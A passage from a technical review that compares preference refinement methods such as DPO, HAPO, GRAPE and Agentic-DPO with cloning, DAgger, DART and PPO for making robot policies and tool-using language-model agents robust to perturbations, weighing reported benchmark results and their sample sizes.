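Refinement alone widens the gap by 24 points, although the refined clone performs no worse at anything. The policy with both refinement and recovery training performs best in both conditions, but recovery training alone gives the smallest gap.

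If a milder perturbation, such as sensor noise, doubles both error rates, the clone succeeds 13% of the time and the refined clone 37%. Refinement nearly triples success under this noise, while the gap stays at about 24 percentage points. Real disturbances lie between these cases. A light push may leave the arm close enough to familiar situations for the refined policy's lower error rate to help.

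### Corrections and deliberate noise

DAgger supplies the missing situations by having an expert label the ones the policy reaches. Laskey and colleagues list three drawbacks: labelling is tedious for people, a half-trained policy may take a real robot into dangerous positions, and retraining after every round takes a lot of computing.

The objection that preference pairs cover only demonstrated situations does not apply when DPO uses pairs that prefer an expert's correction to the policy's own action. But DPO then relies on the same information as DAgger, so a fair test would compare cloning the corrections with using them as preference pairs.

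DART (disturbances for augmenting robot trajectories), a method from Laskey and colleagues, adds random noise to the expert's commands while the expert stays in control. The expert has to correct the resulting deviations, so the recordings contain recoveries. The noise should resemble the clone's own errors, so the researchers train a clone on a first batch of demonstrations, measure how its commands differ from the expert's, and shape the noise for the next batch to match. If the clone tends to miss sideways but rarely in height, the noise pushes the arm mostly sideways.

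They justify this with a bound. If each step's error lies between 0 and 1, the shift over $T$ steps is at most

$$T\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{clone}}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{expert}})}$$

where the two distributions are over whole trajectories. An expert who always acts in exactly the same way gives zero probability to any slip by the clone, so the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless. Noise makes the clone's slips possible under the expert's distribution too, and the bound becomes finite.

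In simulated walking tasks, DART did about as well as DAgger. On the hardest task, which used a humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection, while the policies that DAgger had to run received 80% less reward than the expert. Four people also used DART to train a real robot to reach objects in clutter, and it performed 62% better on average than with ordinary cloning. The theory assumes that noise doesn't disturb the expert's judgement, which may not hold for a person using a joystick that keeps responding incorrectly.

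Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, train recovery without an expert. Their policies plan 20 actions at a time. During training, the researchers alter the arm's recorded joint positions and require only the last ten planned actions to match the demonstration. The policy can use the first ten to return to the demonstrated path.

They compared this with the common approach of adding the same noise but keeping all 20 original actions as the target. Averaged over 51 simulated tasks, a transformer policy succeeded 57.4% of the time with ordinary cloning, 59.3% with the common approach and 67.7% with the free first half. For a diffusion policy, the figures were 47.6%, 46.2% and 56.0%. Training a displaced arm to repeat the original actions therefore helps little, which is further reason to doubt that what a policy learns in familiar situations carries over to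 displaced ones. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because the researchers report its best setting for each task. The tests also used exact positions instead of camera images.

### Smoother policies

A smooth policy changes its action only slightly when its observation changes slightly. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, build this into cloning. They limit the policy's Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest ratio between a change in its action and the change in observation that causes it. If observation errors never exceed $\epsilon$, the worst loss of total reward is at most

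$$\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,L\,\epsilon$$

for a policy that chooses its actions at random, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step and $\gamma$ is the discount. Such a guarantee is something DPO doesn't offer, but it is loose. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the total reward can't exceed 100, while the bound is $10{,}000\,L\epsilon$. It therefore tells us something only if the noise shifts less than 1% of the probability from some actions to others.

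A tight limit can also prevent the policy from copying an expert whose actions change abruptly, for example when the gripper opens. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off but found little loss of performance in practice. The guarantee covers errors in what the policy observes, but not a push that physically moves the arm.

### Broader data and better models

Fei and colleagues also tried training on more varied scenes. They replayed recorded actions in altered simulations, kept more than 20,000 successful trajectories, and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. The new data contained many new camera views but no new starting poses. The model's overall success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

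Xiao and colleagues chose their additional data more selectively, starting from scenes in which all 12 models had failed under a particular combination of perturbations. They collected 11,250 successful trajectories from these scenes and variants of them. After training on these data, π0.5 gained 31.8 points in retained performance on held-out scenes, compared with 10.9 points after training on the larger LIBERO-Plus dataset. The training and test scenes shared the same types of perturbation, so this result mainly supports collecting data for the perturbations one expects.

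Newer models have reduced some of these weaknesses without preference training. *StellaVLA*'s matched policy combines a newer vision-language model with the same style of action output as OpenVLA-OFT, and was trained on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. It succeeded from 60.1% of changed starting poses, compared with 37.2% for OpenVLA-OFT, though it performed less well with a moved camera. Adding the demonstration descriptions and the training to describe movements raised success from changed starting poses to 74.8%. *ΔWAM* (2026), a policy built on a model that predicts how a scene will change, reached 96.2% for changed starting poses and 87.8% overall.

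These gains are larger than many reported gains from refinement, so comparing a refined policy with somebody else's older clone gives little evidence about DPO. A fair comparison requires that the refined policy and the clone share the same base model and demonstrations.

Developers can also leave the policy unchanged and add a supervisor that detects failures while the policy acts. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) does this with recovery prompts. With a checker that could read the simulator's true state, it raised success from 70.9% to 82.6% on ordinary LIBERO tasks and from 66.7% to 73.6% on the hardest LIBERO-Plus tasks tested. *RoboDuo* (2026) uses a coding agent to check each attempt and call for short corrective actions. It improved results where the unchanged policy already succeeded in some attempts under perturbation. The largest gains were up to 30.6 points, on tasks where the robot could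 build on a partly completed attempt.

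## Evidence from robots and simulated control

To find out whether preference refinement makes a cloned policy more stable, one would refine the same clone in several ways and test each version with and without a disturbance. Xia and colleagues came close to this with robot policies that learn from human takeovers, comparing DPO, further cloning on the new data, and their own method, human-assisted action preference optimisation (HAPO).

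### How HAPO learns from takeovers

HAPO builds on Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a relative of DPO that learns from single actions labelled good or bad. The name refers to two psychologists who argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some reference point. Write $r$ for the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ of an action. Training maximises the average of

$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma(r-z_0) & \text{for a good action}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(z_0-r) & \text{for a bad action}\end{cases}$$

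Here $z_0$, the reference point, is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. A good action counts as a gain only if its log-ratio exceeds $z_0$, the amount by which the policy has moved on average.

At the start of training, $r$ and $z_0$ are both zero and every sigmoid equals 0.5. Suppose the policy then raises a good grip's probability from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowers a bad grip's from 0.4 to 0.3, while $z_0$ grows to 0.1. The sigmoids rise to 0.58 for the good grip and 0.60 for the bad one.

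The sigmoid is steepest when $r=z_0$ and flattens in both directions, so this loss gives little weight to examples that the policy already gets right or still gets badly wrong. DPO, by contrast, gives the most weight to pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong. This loss may suit takeover data, because some of the actions labelled as bad were probably fine, and a few examples that the policy keeps getting wrong can't dominate training. But the policy may also fail to learn a difficult action that it should learn.

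The two coefficients depend on how far the policy's current command lies from the recorded one. If $w$ is this distance as a share of the total over the batch, then

$$\lambda_D=1-e^{-\beta_D w},\qquad \lambda_U=e^{-\beta_U w}$$

With both $\beta$ values at 5, a good action with $w=0.3$ gets a coefficient of 0.78 and one with $w=0.05$ gets 0.22. For bad actions, the two coefficients are nearly swapped. Training therefore concentrates on corrections the policy doesn't yet make and mistakes it still makes.

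Each batch is half demonstrated actions, a quarter human corrections and a quarter actions from just before a takeover. The demonstrations serve much the same purpose as a cloning term. After each round of deployment, the current policy becomes the new reference.

### Three disturbances in simulation

The researchers used behaviour cloning to train OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model with 7 billion parameters, on simulated manipulation tasks. They then changed one thing in each of three tasks. In a task where the robot fits a square part over a peg, they placed the peg at random instead of at a fixed point. In a stacking task, they changed the white background to grey. In an assembly task, they gave the red blocks a wood-grain texture.

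For each disturbance, they recorded 20 attempts with human takeovers and added 20 of the original demonstrations. They refined the clone on this mixture with each method, then tested it in the disturbed setting and on the original task. The table shows success rates as percentages.

| Method | Position | Background | Texture | Disturbed average | Original average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 12 | 42 | 10 | 21.3 | 39.3 |
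| DAgger (further cloning) | 18 | 46 | 4 | 22.7 | 30.7 |
| Sirius (cloning weighted towards corrections) | 12 | 42 | 2 | 18.7 | 28.0 |
| DPO with noise-made errors | 14 | 26 | 2 | 14.0 | 33.3 |
| Trajectory-level DPO | 18 | 32 | 8 | 19.3 | 35.3 |
| KTO | 20 | 46 | 6 | 24.0 | 39.3 |
| HAPO | 26 | 46 | 12 | 28.0 | 45.3 |

Both forms of DPO lowered the clone's success rate under disturbance and HAPO raised it, but the samples were small, at 50 trials per task. In 150 disturbed attempts, the clone succeeded 32 times, DPO with noise-generated errors 21 times and HAPO 42 times. Two equally good policies would typically differ by about seven successes in such a test, so HAPO's lead of ten over the clone is encouraging but not conclusive.

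The comparison with the clone is also slightly unfair, because the refined policies were trained in the disturbed settings and the clone was not. The test therefore measures how well each method adapts to a known change. It can't show whether refinement on ordinary data would protect a policy against an unexpected change.

DAgger is a better baseline because it cloned the same takeover data. HAPO beat it by only eight successes in the disturbed settings, 42 to 34. On the original tasks, HAPO led by 22 successes, 68 to 46, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Further cloning had made the policy worse at those tasks, whereas HAPO made it slightly better. The clearest benefit of the preference loss and its reference policy was therefore to preserve existing skills while the policy learned something new.

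DAgger has the smallest robustness gap, 8 points, but only because it got worse at the original tasks. HAPO improved on the clone by about the same amount in both conditions, so its gap of 17.3 points is close to the clone's 18.0.

The weak result for DPO with noise-generated errors is little evidence of how DPO performs on pairs built from real errors. Trajectory-level DPO, which used real errors, did better than DPO with noise-generated errors in both conditions, but still worse than the behaviour-cloned policy. Xia and colleagues attribute its instability to the random sampling of rejected examples.

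Trajectory-level DPO also did badly with a different base model, π0-FAST, on two undisturbed simulated tasks. It lowered success from 68% to 48% on one and from 64% to 52% on the other, while HAPO raised it to 76% and 74%.

### The same comparison on a real arm

The results on a physical robot were more favourable to preference training. The arm had to pick up a square part and fit it over a stick. The researchers trained OpenVLA by behaviour cloning on 100 demonstrations, then refined it using 20 attempts with takeovers. They then moved the stick, replaced the white tablecloth with a brown one or swapped the black stick for a green one, and ran 20 trials per setting.

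| Method | Undisturbed | Position | Background | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 65 | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| DAgger | 65 | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Trajectory-level DPO | 75 | 40 | 20 | 45 |
| HAPO | 85 | 55 | 30 | 55 |

Over the three disturbances, the clone succeeded in 12 of 60 attempts, DAgger in 9, trajectory-level DPO in 21 and HAPO in 28. HAPO's lead over the clone is about three times the difference typically expected from chance. Extra data alone is unlikely to explain this lead, since DAgger also used extra data and did no better than the clone.

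Xia and colleagues do not say whether the 20 takeover attempts came from the ordinary setting or the disturbed ones. The result is good evidence that preference refinement carries over to new conditions if the attempts came from the ordinary setting, but it is another case of adaptation if they came from the disturbed ones.

The refined policies also responded differently to mistakes. They retried failed grasps, and when a part did not fit, they shifted the gripper until it did. The human corrections had included examples of such recoveries.

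### Thirty real tasks and fifteen pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested a wider range of changes with their method GRAPE, which applies the trajectory-level DPO loss to scored attempts. They fine-tuned OpenVLA by behaviour cloning on 320 demonstrations in which a robot arm picked up objects, pressed buttons or knocked things over. The resulting policy then attempted each of 15 tasks five times. For each task, they paired the best-scoring attempt with the worst, so the preference set contained only 30 trajectories.

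Each policy was tested ten times on each of 30 tasks. Four tasks resembled the demonstrations, and the other 26 differed from them in some way. The table compares the behaviour-cloned policy with GRAPE and with a version of DPO that learns from preferences about single steps.

| Change | Attempts per policy | Clone | Step-wise DPO | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 45.0 | 50.0 | 67.5 |
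| Cluttered backgrounds or extra objects | 80 | 35.0 | 42.5 | 55.0 |
| Unfamiliar objects to pick up | 40 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Different actions | 70 | 24.3 | 30.0 | 35.7 |
| Reworded instructions | 40 | 45.0 | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Instructions about left and right | 30 | 20.0 | 33.3 | 46.7 |
| All tasks | 300 | 32.3 | 39.3 | 50.3 |

GRAPE came first in every row, and its overall lead of 54 successes over the clone is far too large to be due to chance. GRAPE helped most with unfamiliar objects and least with reworded instructions. The different actions included folding a towel, which was not in the demonstrations. GRAPE succeeded in 5 of 20 attempts and step-wise DPO in 3.

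Some of the changed tasks may not have been new to the refined policies. The 15 practice tasks included three with buttons and two in which the arm knocked something over, and the test of different actions included the same number of each. If these were the same tasks, GRAPE had already practised five of the test's seven tasks, although in cleaner surroundings.

Across the 26 changed tasks, success rose from 30.4% to 47.7%, a gain of 17.3 points, compared with a gain of 22.5 points on the four familiar tasks. GRAPE made the policy much more successful in changed conditions, but the gap between familiar and changed tasks widened from 14.6 to 19.8 points.

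### How much of GRAPE's gain comes from extra rollouts

GRAPE used successful attempts by the policy itself, which the clone lacked. Cloning those attempts might have produced part of the improvement, but the comparison doesn't include that baseline. On the real arm, there were less than 5% as many chosen attempts as demonstrations, so the amount of extra data can't explain much of the improvement. The missing baseline matters more in simulation, where the preference set contained 80 attempts, compared with 100 demonstrations.

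In a simulated experiment on how to select pairs, the clone succeeded 29.5% of the time. Pairing a random success with a random failure raised this to 34.6%, while the full scoring method raised it to 43.1%. This suggests that successful rollouts alone are not enough to produce most of the gain, at least through the DPO loss. But a carefully selected attempt is also a better example to copy, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of preferences from that of better demonstrations.

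Step-wise DPO reached 33.7% success in the same simulation, almost as much as trajectory-level DPO with random pairs, so much of GRAPE's advantage over step-wise DPO may come from its choice of pairs rather than its loss. Further rounds of fresh attempts added little. The second raised success to 44.8% and the third to 44.9%.

### When the policy practises online

In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared DPO on stored attempts with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that keeps collecting new ones. They trained OpenVLA on a simulated task, placing an object on a plate. For DPO, they used the trajectory-level loss of Zhang and colleagues, but ranked attempts only by a simple reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1 for placing it. PPO outperformed DPO in runs with two random seeds.

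The researchers suggest that such a sparse reward made it hard to tell good attempts from bad ones. The weak results from random pairs in GRAPE fit this explanation. The researchers also suspect that the stored attempts differed too much from the situations the policy reached after training changed it. They didn't test either idea separately.

They then compared PPO with cloning under 15 kinds of change, but left DPO out. The results therefore show what online practice can add to a vision-language-action model, but not how DPO performs in unfamiliar conditions.

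The cloned policy learned from 16,000 demonstrations by a motion planner, a program that computes paths for the arm. Adding more demonstrations did not improve the clone, so PPO did not outperform it merely because it had too little data. Both policies trained with varied tables, objects and positions. The table shows selected results, averaged over three seeds.

| Test condition | Cloning | PPO | Difference |
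|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 78.1 | 93.8 | 15.7 |
| New table surface | 71.9 | 84.4 | 12.5 |
| Strong texture over the arm and objects | 55.7 | 63.0 | 7.3 |
| Strong noise over the whole image | 50.5 | 66.7 | 16.2 |
| New objects | 45.3 | 71.4 | 26.1 |
| Reworded instructions | 67.2 | 89.1 | 21.9 |
| New object and plate positions | 56.8 | 80.7 | 23.9 |
| New starting pose of the arm | 33.9 | 79.7 | 45.8 |
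| Object moves during the attempt | 28.6 | 74.5 | 45.9 |

PPO still succeeded more often than cloning when the images changed, but its lead was no larger than in ordinary conditions. Liu and colleagues conclude that online training did not make vision more robust. It did help with new objects and instructions, and it helped most when the arm or the object was in an unexpected place. On LIBERO-Plus, changed starting poses had also harmed cloned policies the most.

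The training data explain much of this pattern. The motion planner's demonstrations followed a narrow set of paths and never contained a failed grasp. PPO's attempts covered a wider area and more gripper angles, and many went wrong, so the policy could learn how to continue after an error. When an object moved, the cloned policy often acted as if it had not moved, while the PPO policy followed it. Neither policy saw new kinds of visual noise during training or learned to ignore them.

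The study compared PPO only with cloning from clean demonstrations, on one type of task and in simulation. Cloning might catch up if the demonstrations included recoveries from errors, as they do in DART.

### Teaching a policy to avoid costs

Preference pairs can also teach a policy what to avoid while it completes a task. Zhang and colleagues trained one version of GRAPE to avoid collisions and another to avoid long paths. On the real arm, the safety version cut the collision rate from the clone's 53.3% to 29.8%. The efficiency version shortened attempts from 142 to 126 steps but collided in 58.5% of them, slightly more often than the clone.

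In *PREFINE*, Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026) studied this more closely on 12 simulated control tasks, such as running without exceeding a speed limit. They cloned a policy from high-reward recordings, whether safe or unsafe, and froze it as the reference. For refinement, they used 100 safe and 20 unsafe recordings per task.

The method builds a pair of actions for every recorded situation. In a safe recording, the recorded action is the preferred one and an action sampled from the current policy is the rejected one. In an unsafe recording, the roles are reversed. The loss combines DPO on all pairs with a cloning term on the safe actions.

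These labels are only guesses, because a sampled action may be safer than the recorded one from a safe run. On a simulated walker, the researchers estimated that about 54% of the labels were contradictory early in training and 38% later. Taking the alternative action from the most similar situation in the other recordings, where one existed, produced even more contradictions.

The refined policies were much safer. Their average cost across the 12 tasks fell from 5.65 to 0.36, where 1 is the permitted limit, and 11 of the 12 policies stayed within that limit. The average normalised reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.87 to 0.65, although Verma and colleagues describe the original performance as retained.

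Cloning the safe recordings alone gave an average reward of 0.57 and a cost of 2.14, so refinement was better overall. The advantage came from seven of the tasks. On the other five, cloning did about as well as refinement, with a reward of 0.64 and a cost of 0.59, compared with 0.63 and 0.56 for the refined policies.

The cloning term was essential. Removing it reduced costs even further, but the reward collapsed within the first 10,000 training steps, probably because the unsafe recordings also contain plenty of skilful movement. The situations in the safe and unsafe recordings overlapped by roughly 70%, so making every action from an unsafe run less likely also suppresses many actions that the task requires.

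The tests labelled as robustness tests in *PREFINE* vary the permitted cost and the number of recordings, but keep the simulated bodies and their surroundings the same. The results show that DPO with a cloning term can remove a known fault from a cloned controller, but they don't show that the controller can then withstand a push.

### A longer task than the recorded ones

Sharifullin and colleagues tested an agent that reads insurance rules before deciding on a medical procedure. Its recorded runs were three to eight steps long, but the test made a mild change by allowing up to 20. Trajectory-level DPO could not extend the agent's behaviour beyond the recorded lengths, so the researchers paired single actions from a better and a worse run at the same step. This version reached 92% accuracy.

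In this task, learning something useful about each step evidently mattered more than using an exactly derived loss. In theory, the trajectory-level loss should have worked better, because fetching a passage is deterministic.

Accuracy also rose with the strength of the anchor, from 79.5% with $\beta=0.5$ to 85.5% with $\beta=1$ and 92% with $\beta=3$. But the runs with larger $\beta$ also trained for longer, up to 2,000 passes instead of 500, so the comparison can't separate the effect of $\beta$ from that of longer training. These values of $\beta$ are far larger than those that worked best for chatbots, as one would expect for a policy that chooses among 11 actions instead of writing long texts.

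All remaining errors fell on three imaging procedures whose rules share much of their wording with those of other procedures. The refined agent scored 75%, 60% and 74% on these, the same as the clone, so DPO had not improved its decisions where the clone was weak.

### What separates the successes from the failures

The next table shows how many percentage points each method gained over cloning in the robot results, in normal and in disturbed conditions. The PPO figures are averages over five visual changes and three changes to positions or movement.

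| Method and test | Gain in normal conditions | Gain under disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with noise-made errors, simulation | −6.0 | −7.3 |
| Trajectory-level DPO, simulation | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| HAPO, simulation | +6.0 | +6.7 |
| Trajectory-level DPO, real insertion task | +10.0 | +15.0 |
| HAPO, real insertion task | +20.0 | +26.7 |
| Step-wise DPO, 30 real tasks | +5.0 | +7.3 |
| GRAPE, 30 real tasks | +22.5 | +17.3 |
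| PPO, visual changes | +15.7 | +12.4 |
| PPO, changed positions and movement | +15.7 | +38.5 |

For the preference methods, the two gains always have the same sign and never differ by more than 7 points. Methods that improved the policy in general also improved it under disturbance by a similar amount. These figures give no evidence that preference losses offer special protection against disturbances, although a modest extra benefit could go undetected in samples this small.

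Whether refinement succeeds depends on more than the loss function. Trajectory-level DPO harmed the policy in one simulation but helped on both real arms. The quality of the pairs explains part of this, since pairs chosen by GRAPE's careful scoring improved the policy far more than random pairs of successes and failures. Pair quality doesn't explain why takeover data worked better for trajectory-level DPO on the real insertion task than in simulation. Chance may have contributed, since each setting had only 20 trials.

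Methods that kept hold of good behaviour also did better. HAPO mixes demonstrations into every batch, and *PREFINE* failed without its cloning term.

PPO's large gain when positions changed came with practice in situations missing from the demonstrations. HAPO's corrections gave some of the same experience on a smaller scale. Developers who want the block-stacking arm to withstand knocks would therefore do better to record a few takeovers after real knocks than to collect many more preference pairs at an undisturbed table.

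## Evidence from language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text, such as a search query or a call to a booking tool, and reading the response. Researchers can run such agents on hundreds of tasks, so these studies have larger samples than studies of robot arms. But most of the early studies tested agents on unfamiliar tasks and did not disturb familiar ones, so they provide only indirect evidence about stability under perturbation.

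### Pairing failed attempts with expert ones

In *Trial and Error*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2024) applied the two stages to agents, using exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO). They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to imitate expert trajectories from three text environments: an online shop, school science experiments and household chores. The trained model then attempted each training task once. Whenever its reward differed from the expert's, the researchers paired the two trajectories, labelling the one with the higher reward as chosen and the other as rejected. They then refined the model on these pairs with the trajectory-level DPO loss.

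The science and household environments include extra test tasks of a kind absent from training. For example, an agent that practised boiling water may have to boil lead. The table shows average rewards on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | Science, seen | Science, unseen | Household, seen | Household, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Further cloning with the agent's own successes | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
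| PPO | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

The second row is the baseline missing from the tests of GRAPE on robots. Cloning the agent's own successful attempts added only 1.3 points on the unseen science tasks, while ETO added 12, so most of ETO's gain there must have come from contrasting successes with failures rather than from having more good examples.

ETO also narrowed the gap between seen and unseen science tasks, from 14.4 to 8.8 points. The gap shrank from 10.5 to 2.8 points with a larger Llama 2 model and from 11.6 to 6.0 with a Mistral model. On the household tasks, the behaviour-cloned model did better on the unseen set, and ETO helped more on the seen set.

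These results suggest that refinement helps most where conditions are new, but Shi and colleagues later found the opposite with the same base model. They reran ETO to compare it with DMPO, their loss that gives early steps more weight. Their clone scored 56.8 on seen science tasks and 56.0 on unseen ones. ETO raised these scores to 68.5 and 61.1, and DMPO raised them to 72.4 and 61.7. Refinement improved both scores in both studies, but here the gap between seen and unseen tasks widened from 0.8 points to 7.4 with ETO and 10.7 with DMPO. The clones in the two studies differed by more than 10 points on the seen tasks, so the effect of refinement on the gap may depend heavily on how the clone was trained.

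Two rounds of ETO improved the agent in the shopping and science environments, but further rounds reduced its performance. In the household environment, the agent performed worse after a second round than after behaviour cloning alone. Song and colleagues attribute these declines to overfitting, because every round used the same tasks and expert trajectories.

### Noise in the rejected trajectories

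Shi and colleagues also tested whether DMPO is robust to noise in the training data. In the noisy setting, they used the cloned agents' repetitive or meaningless attempts as the rejected trajectories. They left the test environments undisturbed.

DMPO scored higher than DPO in eight of ten comparisons across two base models, by at most 2.5 points. It trailed DPO by the most on seen household tasks, at 4.1 points. DPO's results worsened rapidly as the noisy trajectories grew longer, while DMPO's stayed fairly stable. When the data were noisy, DMPO worked best with a smaller discount factor, which gives late steps even less weight.

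Even with noisy preference pairs, DPO raised the behaviour-cloned Llama 2 agent's score by 3.3 points on science tasks seen in training and by 1.6 points on unseen ones. This is useful to developers who can't clean their data, but an agent trained this way might still fail when someone renames a tool.

### Showing the same decision in several formats

Chen and Yuille did test agents under perturbation. Their method, Agentic-DPO, adds two things to the basic recipe: rejected actions that the policy itself is likely to choose, and training examples in several formats. It works as follows:

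1. Clone the expert trajectories, showing the same decisions in different formats.
2. Freeze a copy of the clone as the reference.
3. Pair the expert's actions with the current policy's most likely mistakes, sampled in the same situations.
4. Train on the resulting pairs with the DPO loss and a cloning term.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, five times in all, with new rejected actions each time.

The agent never carries out the sampled actions, so training needs no working environment. The method also divides $\beta$ by the square root of the longer action's length, which stops long actions from dominating the loss.

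The formats matter because an agent's action is text that combines a decision with a notation. If every example uses one notation, DPO may partly learn to prefer a notation instead of a decision. Chen and Yuille therefore use four formats, which combine one of two notations for tool calls with either the original tool names or new ones. Both actions in a pair use the same format, so they differ only in the decision.

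A second kind of rewriting inserts a wrong action and an error message into the history before the expert's next action, which stays the same. This teaches the agent to continue correctly after a failed step, even though the expert made no such mistake.

### Accuracy on perturbed tool calls

The main test used StableToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks, with nine kinds of perturbation. The perturbations rename tools or their fields, replace names with aliases, reorder arguments, change the notation, add filler text, move the relevant information, add unrelated tools or shorten the descriptions. None of them changes the correct decision. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3.5-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, averaged over three random seeds.

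| Training | Normal | Perturbed | Points lost | Share of normal accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 57.1 | 52.3 | 4.8 | 8.4% |
| Cloning with rewriting | 83.4 | 81.1 | 2.3 | 2.8% |
| Agentic-DPO without rewriting | 88.0 | 76.6 | 11.4 | 13.0% |
| Agentic-DPO without the cloning term | 72.5 | 68.2 | 4.3 | 5.9% |
| Full Agentic-DPO | 90.9 | 85.5 | 5.4 | 5.9% |

The full method raised perturbed accuracy by 33 points, but the robustness gap grew slightly, from 4.8 to 5.4 points. Because normal accuracy was also much higher, the share of it lost to perturbation fell from 8.4% to 5.9%.

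Without rewriting, refinement still raised perturbed accuracy by 24 points, but it more than doubled the gap. The policy became much better at choosing tools in the familiar format, and only part of that improvement carried over to other formats.

The results for Gemma3-4B, a model from another family, were different in one respect.

| Training | Normal | Perturbed | Points lost | Share of normal accuracy lost |
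|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 65.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 23.4% |
| Cloning with rewriting | 72.4 | 70.1 | 2.3 | 3.2% |
| Agentic-DPO without rewriting | 74.4 | 64.0 | 10.4 | 14.0% |
| Agentic-DPO without the cloning term | 62.5 | 58.1 | 4.4 | 7.0% |
| Full Agentic-DPO | 76.5 | 72.8 | 3.7 | 4.8% |

Here the clone was much more fragile, and refinement narrowed the gap even without rewriting. Preference training alone can therefore widen or narrow the gap. Rewriting reduced the gap in both models, and cloning with rewriting left the smallest gap.

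The two kinds of rewriting seem to work only in combination. On the Qwen model, perturbed accuracy was 85.5% with both, 78.5% with format changes alone, 75.3% with inserted errors alone and 76.6% with neither. Chen and Yuille don't explain why the combination helps so much more than either part.

Two of the nine perturbations, renamed tools and changed notation, resemble the formats used in training. The full method averaged 89.6% accuracy on these two and 86.9% on the other seven, so it did more than memorise the training formats. Some of the seven, such as renamed fields, are similar to these two. But accuracy was still 84.5% on the hardest of the nine, adding unrelated tools, which has no counterpart in training.

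The gap also narrowed in larger Qwen models. In the 4-billion-parameter model, it fell from 4.7 points after cloning to 1.9 after the full method, and in the 9-billion-parameter model it fell from 4.3 to 2.1.

### How much comes from the preference loss

Cloning on the same rewritten data is the fairest baseline, and it accounts for most of the improvement. By the figures above, the preference stage added 4.4 points of perturbed accuracy for the small Qwen model, 2.7 for Gemma and 1.9 for the 9-billion-parameter model.

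However, the baseline is uncertain. After cloning with rewriting, the small Qwen model scores 81.1% under perturbation in the main results but averages only about 61% in the breakdown by type of perturbation, where the spread between seeds is more than 20 points instead of 2.8. The figures for plain cloning agree across the tables, and those for the full method differ by only 2 points. Chen and Yuille do not explain the discrepancy, though one or more failed training runs could produce such a spread. The preference stage added either about 4 points or about 26, depending on which baseline figure is right.

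The full method also trained for longer than the baseline. Chen and Yuille describe the baseline as their method with zero rounds of refinement, so the full method had five more rounds, all with a cloning term in the loss. Because the method's first steps are almost entirely further cloning, a fair test would need an equally long run of cloning on the rewritten data.

The preference loss was not enough by itself. Both models started from cloning with rewriting, but without the cloning term they ended up about 10 points below that method's normal accuracy.

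Preference training made a much larger difference in longer tasks. In the retail part of τ-bench, an agent helps a simulated customer over many turns, and the researchers did not perturb these conversations. The 9-billion-parameter model succeeded 21.7% of the time after cloning, 23.8% after cloning with rewriting and 41.4% after the full method, which adds the preference stage. That stage added nearly 18 points, compared with 2 from rewriting. On unperturbed StableToolBench tasks, rewriting had added 14 points and the preference stage 2. An agent has many chances to go wrong in a customer conversation, so avoiding its most likely mistakes may help repeatedly.

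The full Agentic-DPO method did about as well on τ-bench as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which succeeded 40.0% of the time. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts at each task and reinforces those that beat the group's average. A GRPO training step took 13.6 times as long as a behaviour cloning step, while an Agentic-DPO step took 1.6 times as long.

The researchers also tested transfer to another benchmark by training the same model on one collection of tool calls and testing it on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). On the "live" part of that benchmark, cloning lowered the untrained model's score from 56.1 to 51.5, while the full method raised it to 57.2. HAPO's robot tests showed a similar pattern. But the BFCL test did not include cloning with rewriting, which might also have prevented the drop.

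### Refining without cloning first

When Chen and Yuille applied direct preference optimisation without the initial cloning stage, accuracy fell to 0% in both models. The outputs drifted from the required format until the benchmark could no longer parse them as tool calls. The Qwen model had scored 45.2% before any of this training, so the refinement removed an ability the model already had.

Song and colleagues found a milder version of this in the online shop. They skipped the expert demonstrations and trained Llama 2 with DPO on pairs of its own attempts, and its reward fell from 17.9 to 12.5. When they first cloned the model's own successful attempts, the reward rose to 48.4, and DPO then raised it to 51.2. Expert demonstrations are therefore not strictly necessary, but DPO worked only once the policy could already do the task reasonably well.

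In *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared SFT, DPO and PPO as alternatives, not as successive stages. They had an untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answer questions by searching Wikipedia or medical texts, and kept the attempts that ended in a correct answer. At each step of these attempts, they sampled several possible next actions and had GPT-4o rank them. SFT trained the model to copy the preferred actions, DPO trained it on pairs of preferred and lower-ranked actions, and PPO used a reward model fitted to the same pairs.

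For agents that answer after at most one search, SFT was enough. Agents that search repeatedly gained more from DPO or PPO. The largest gains came from applying DPO to the researchers' own agent, which drafts an answer, finds the first unsupported claim and searches for evidence on it. DPO raised this agent's average F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, by 3.92%. According to the researchers, the agent benefits from seeing which searches to avoid because most possible searches are useless.

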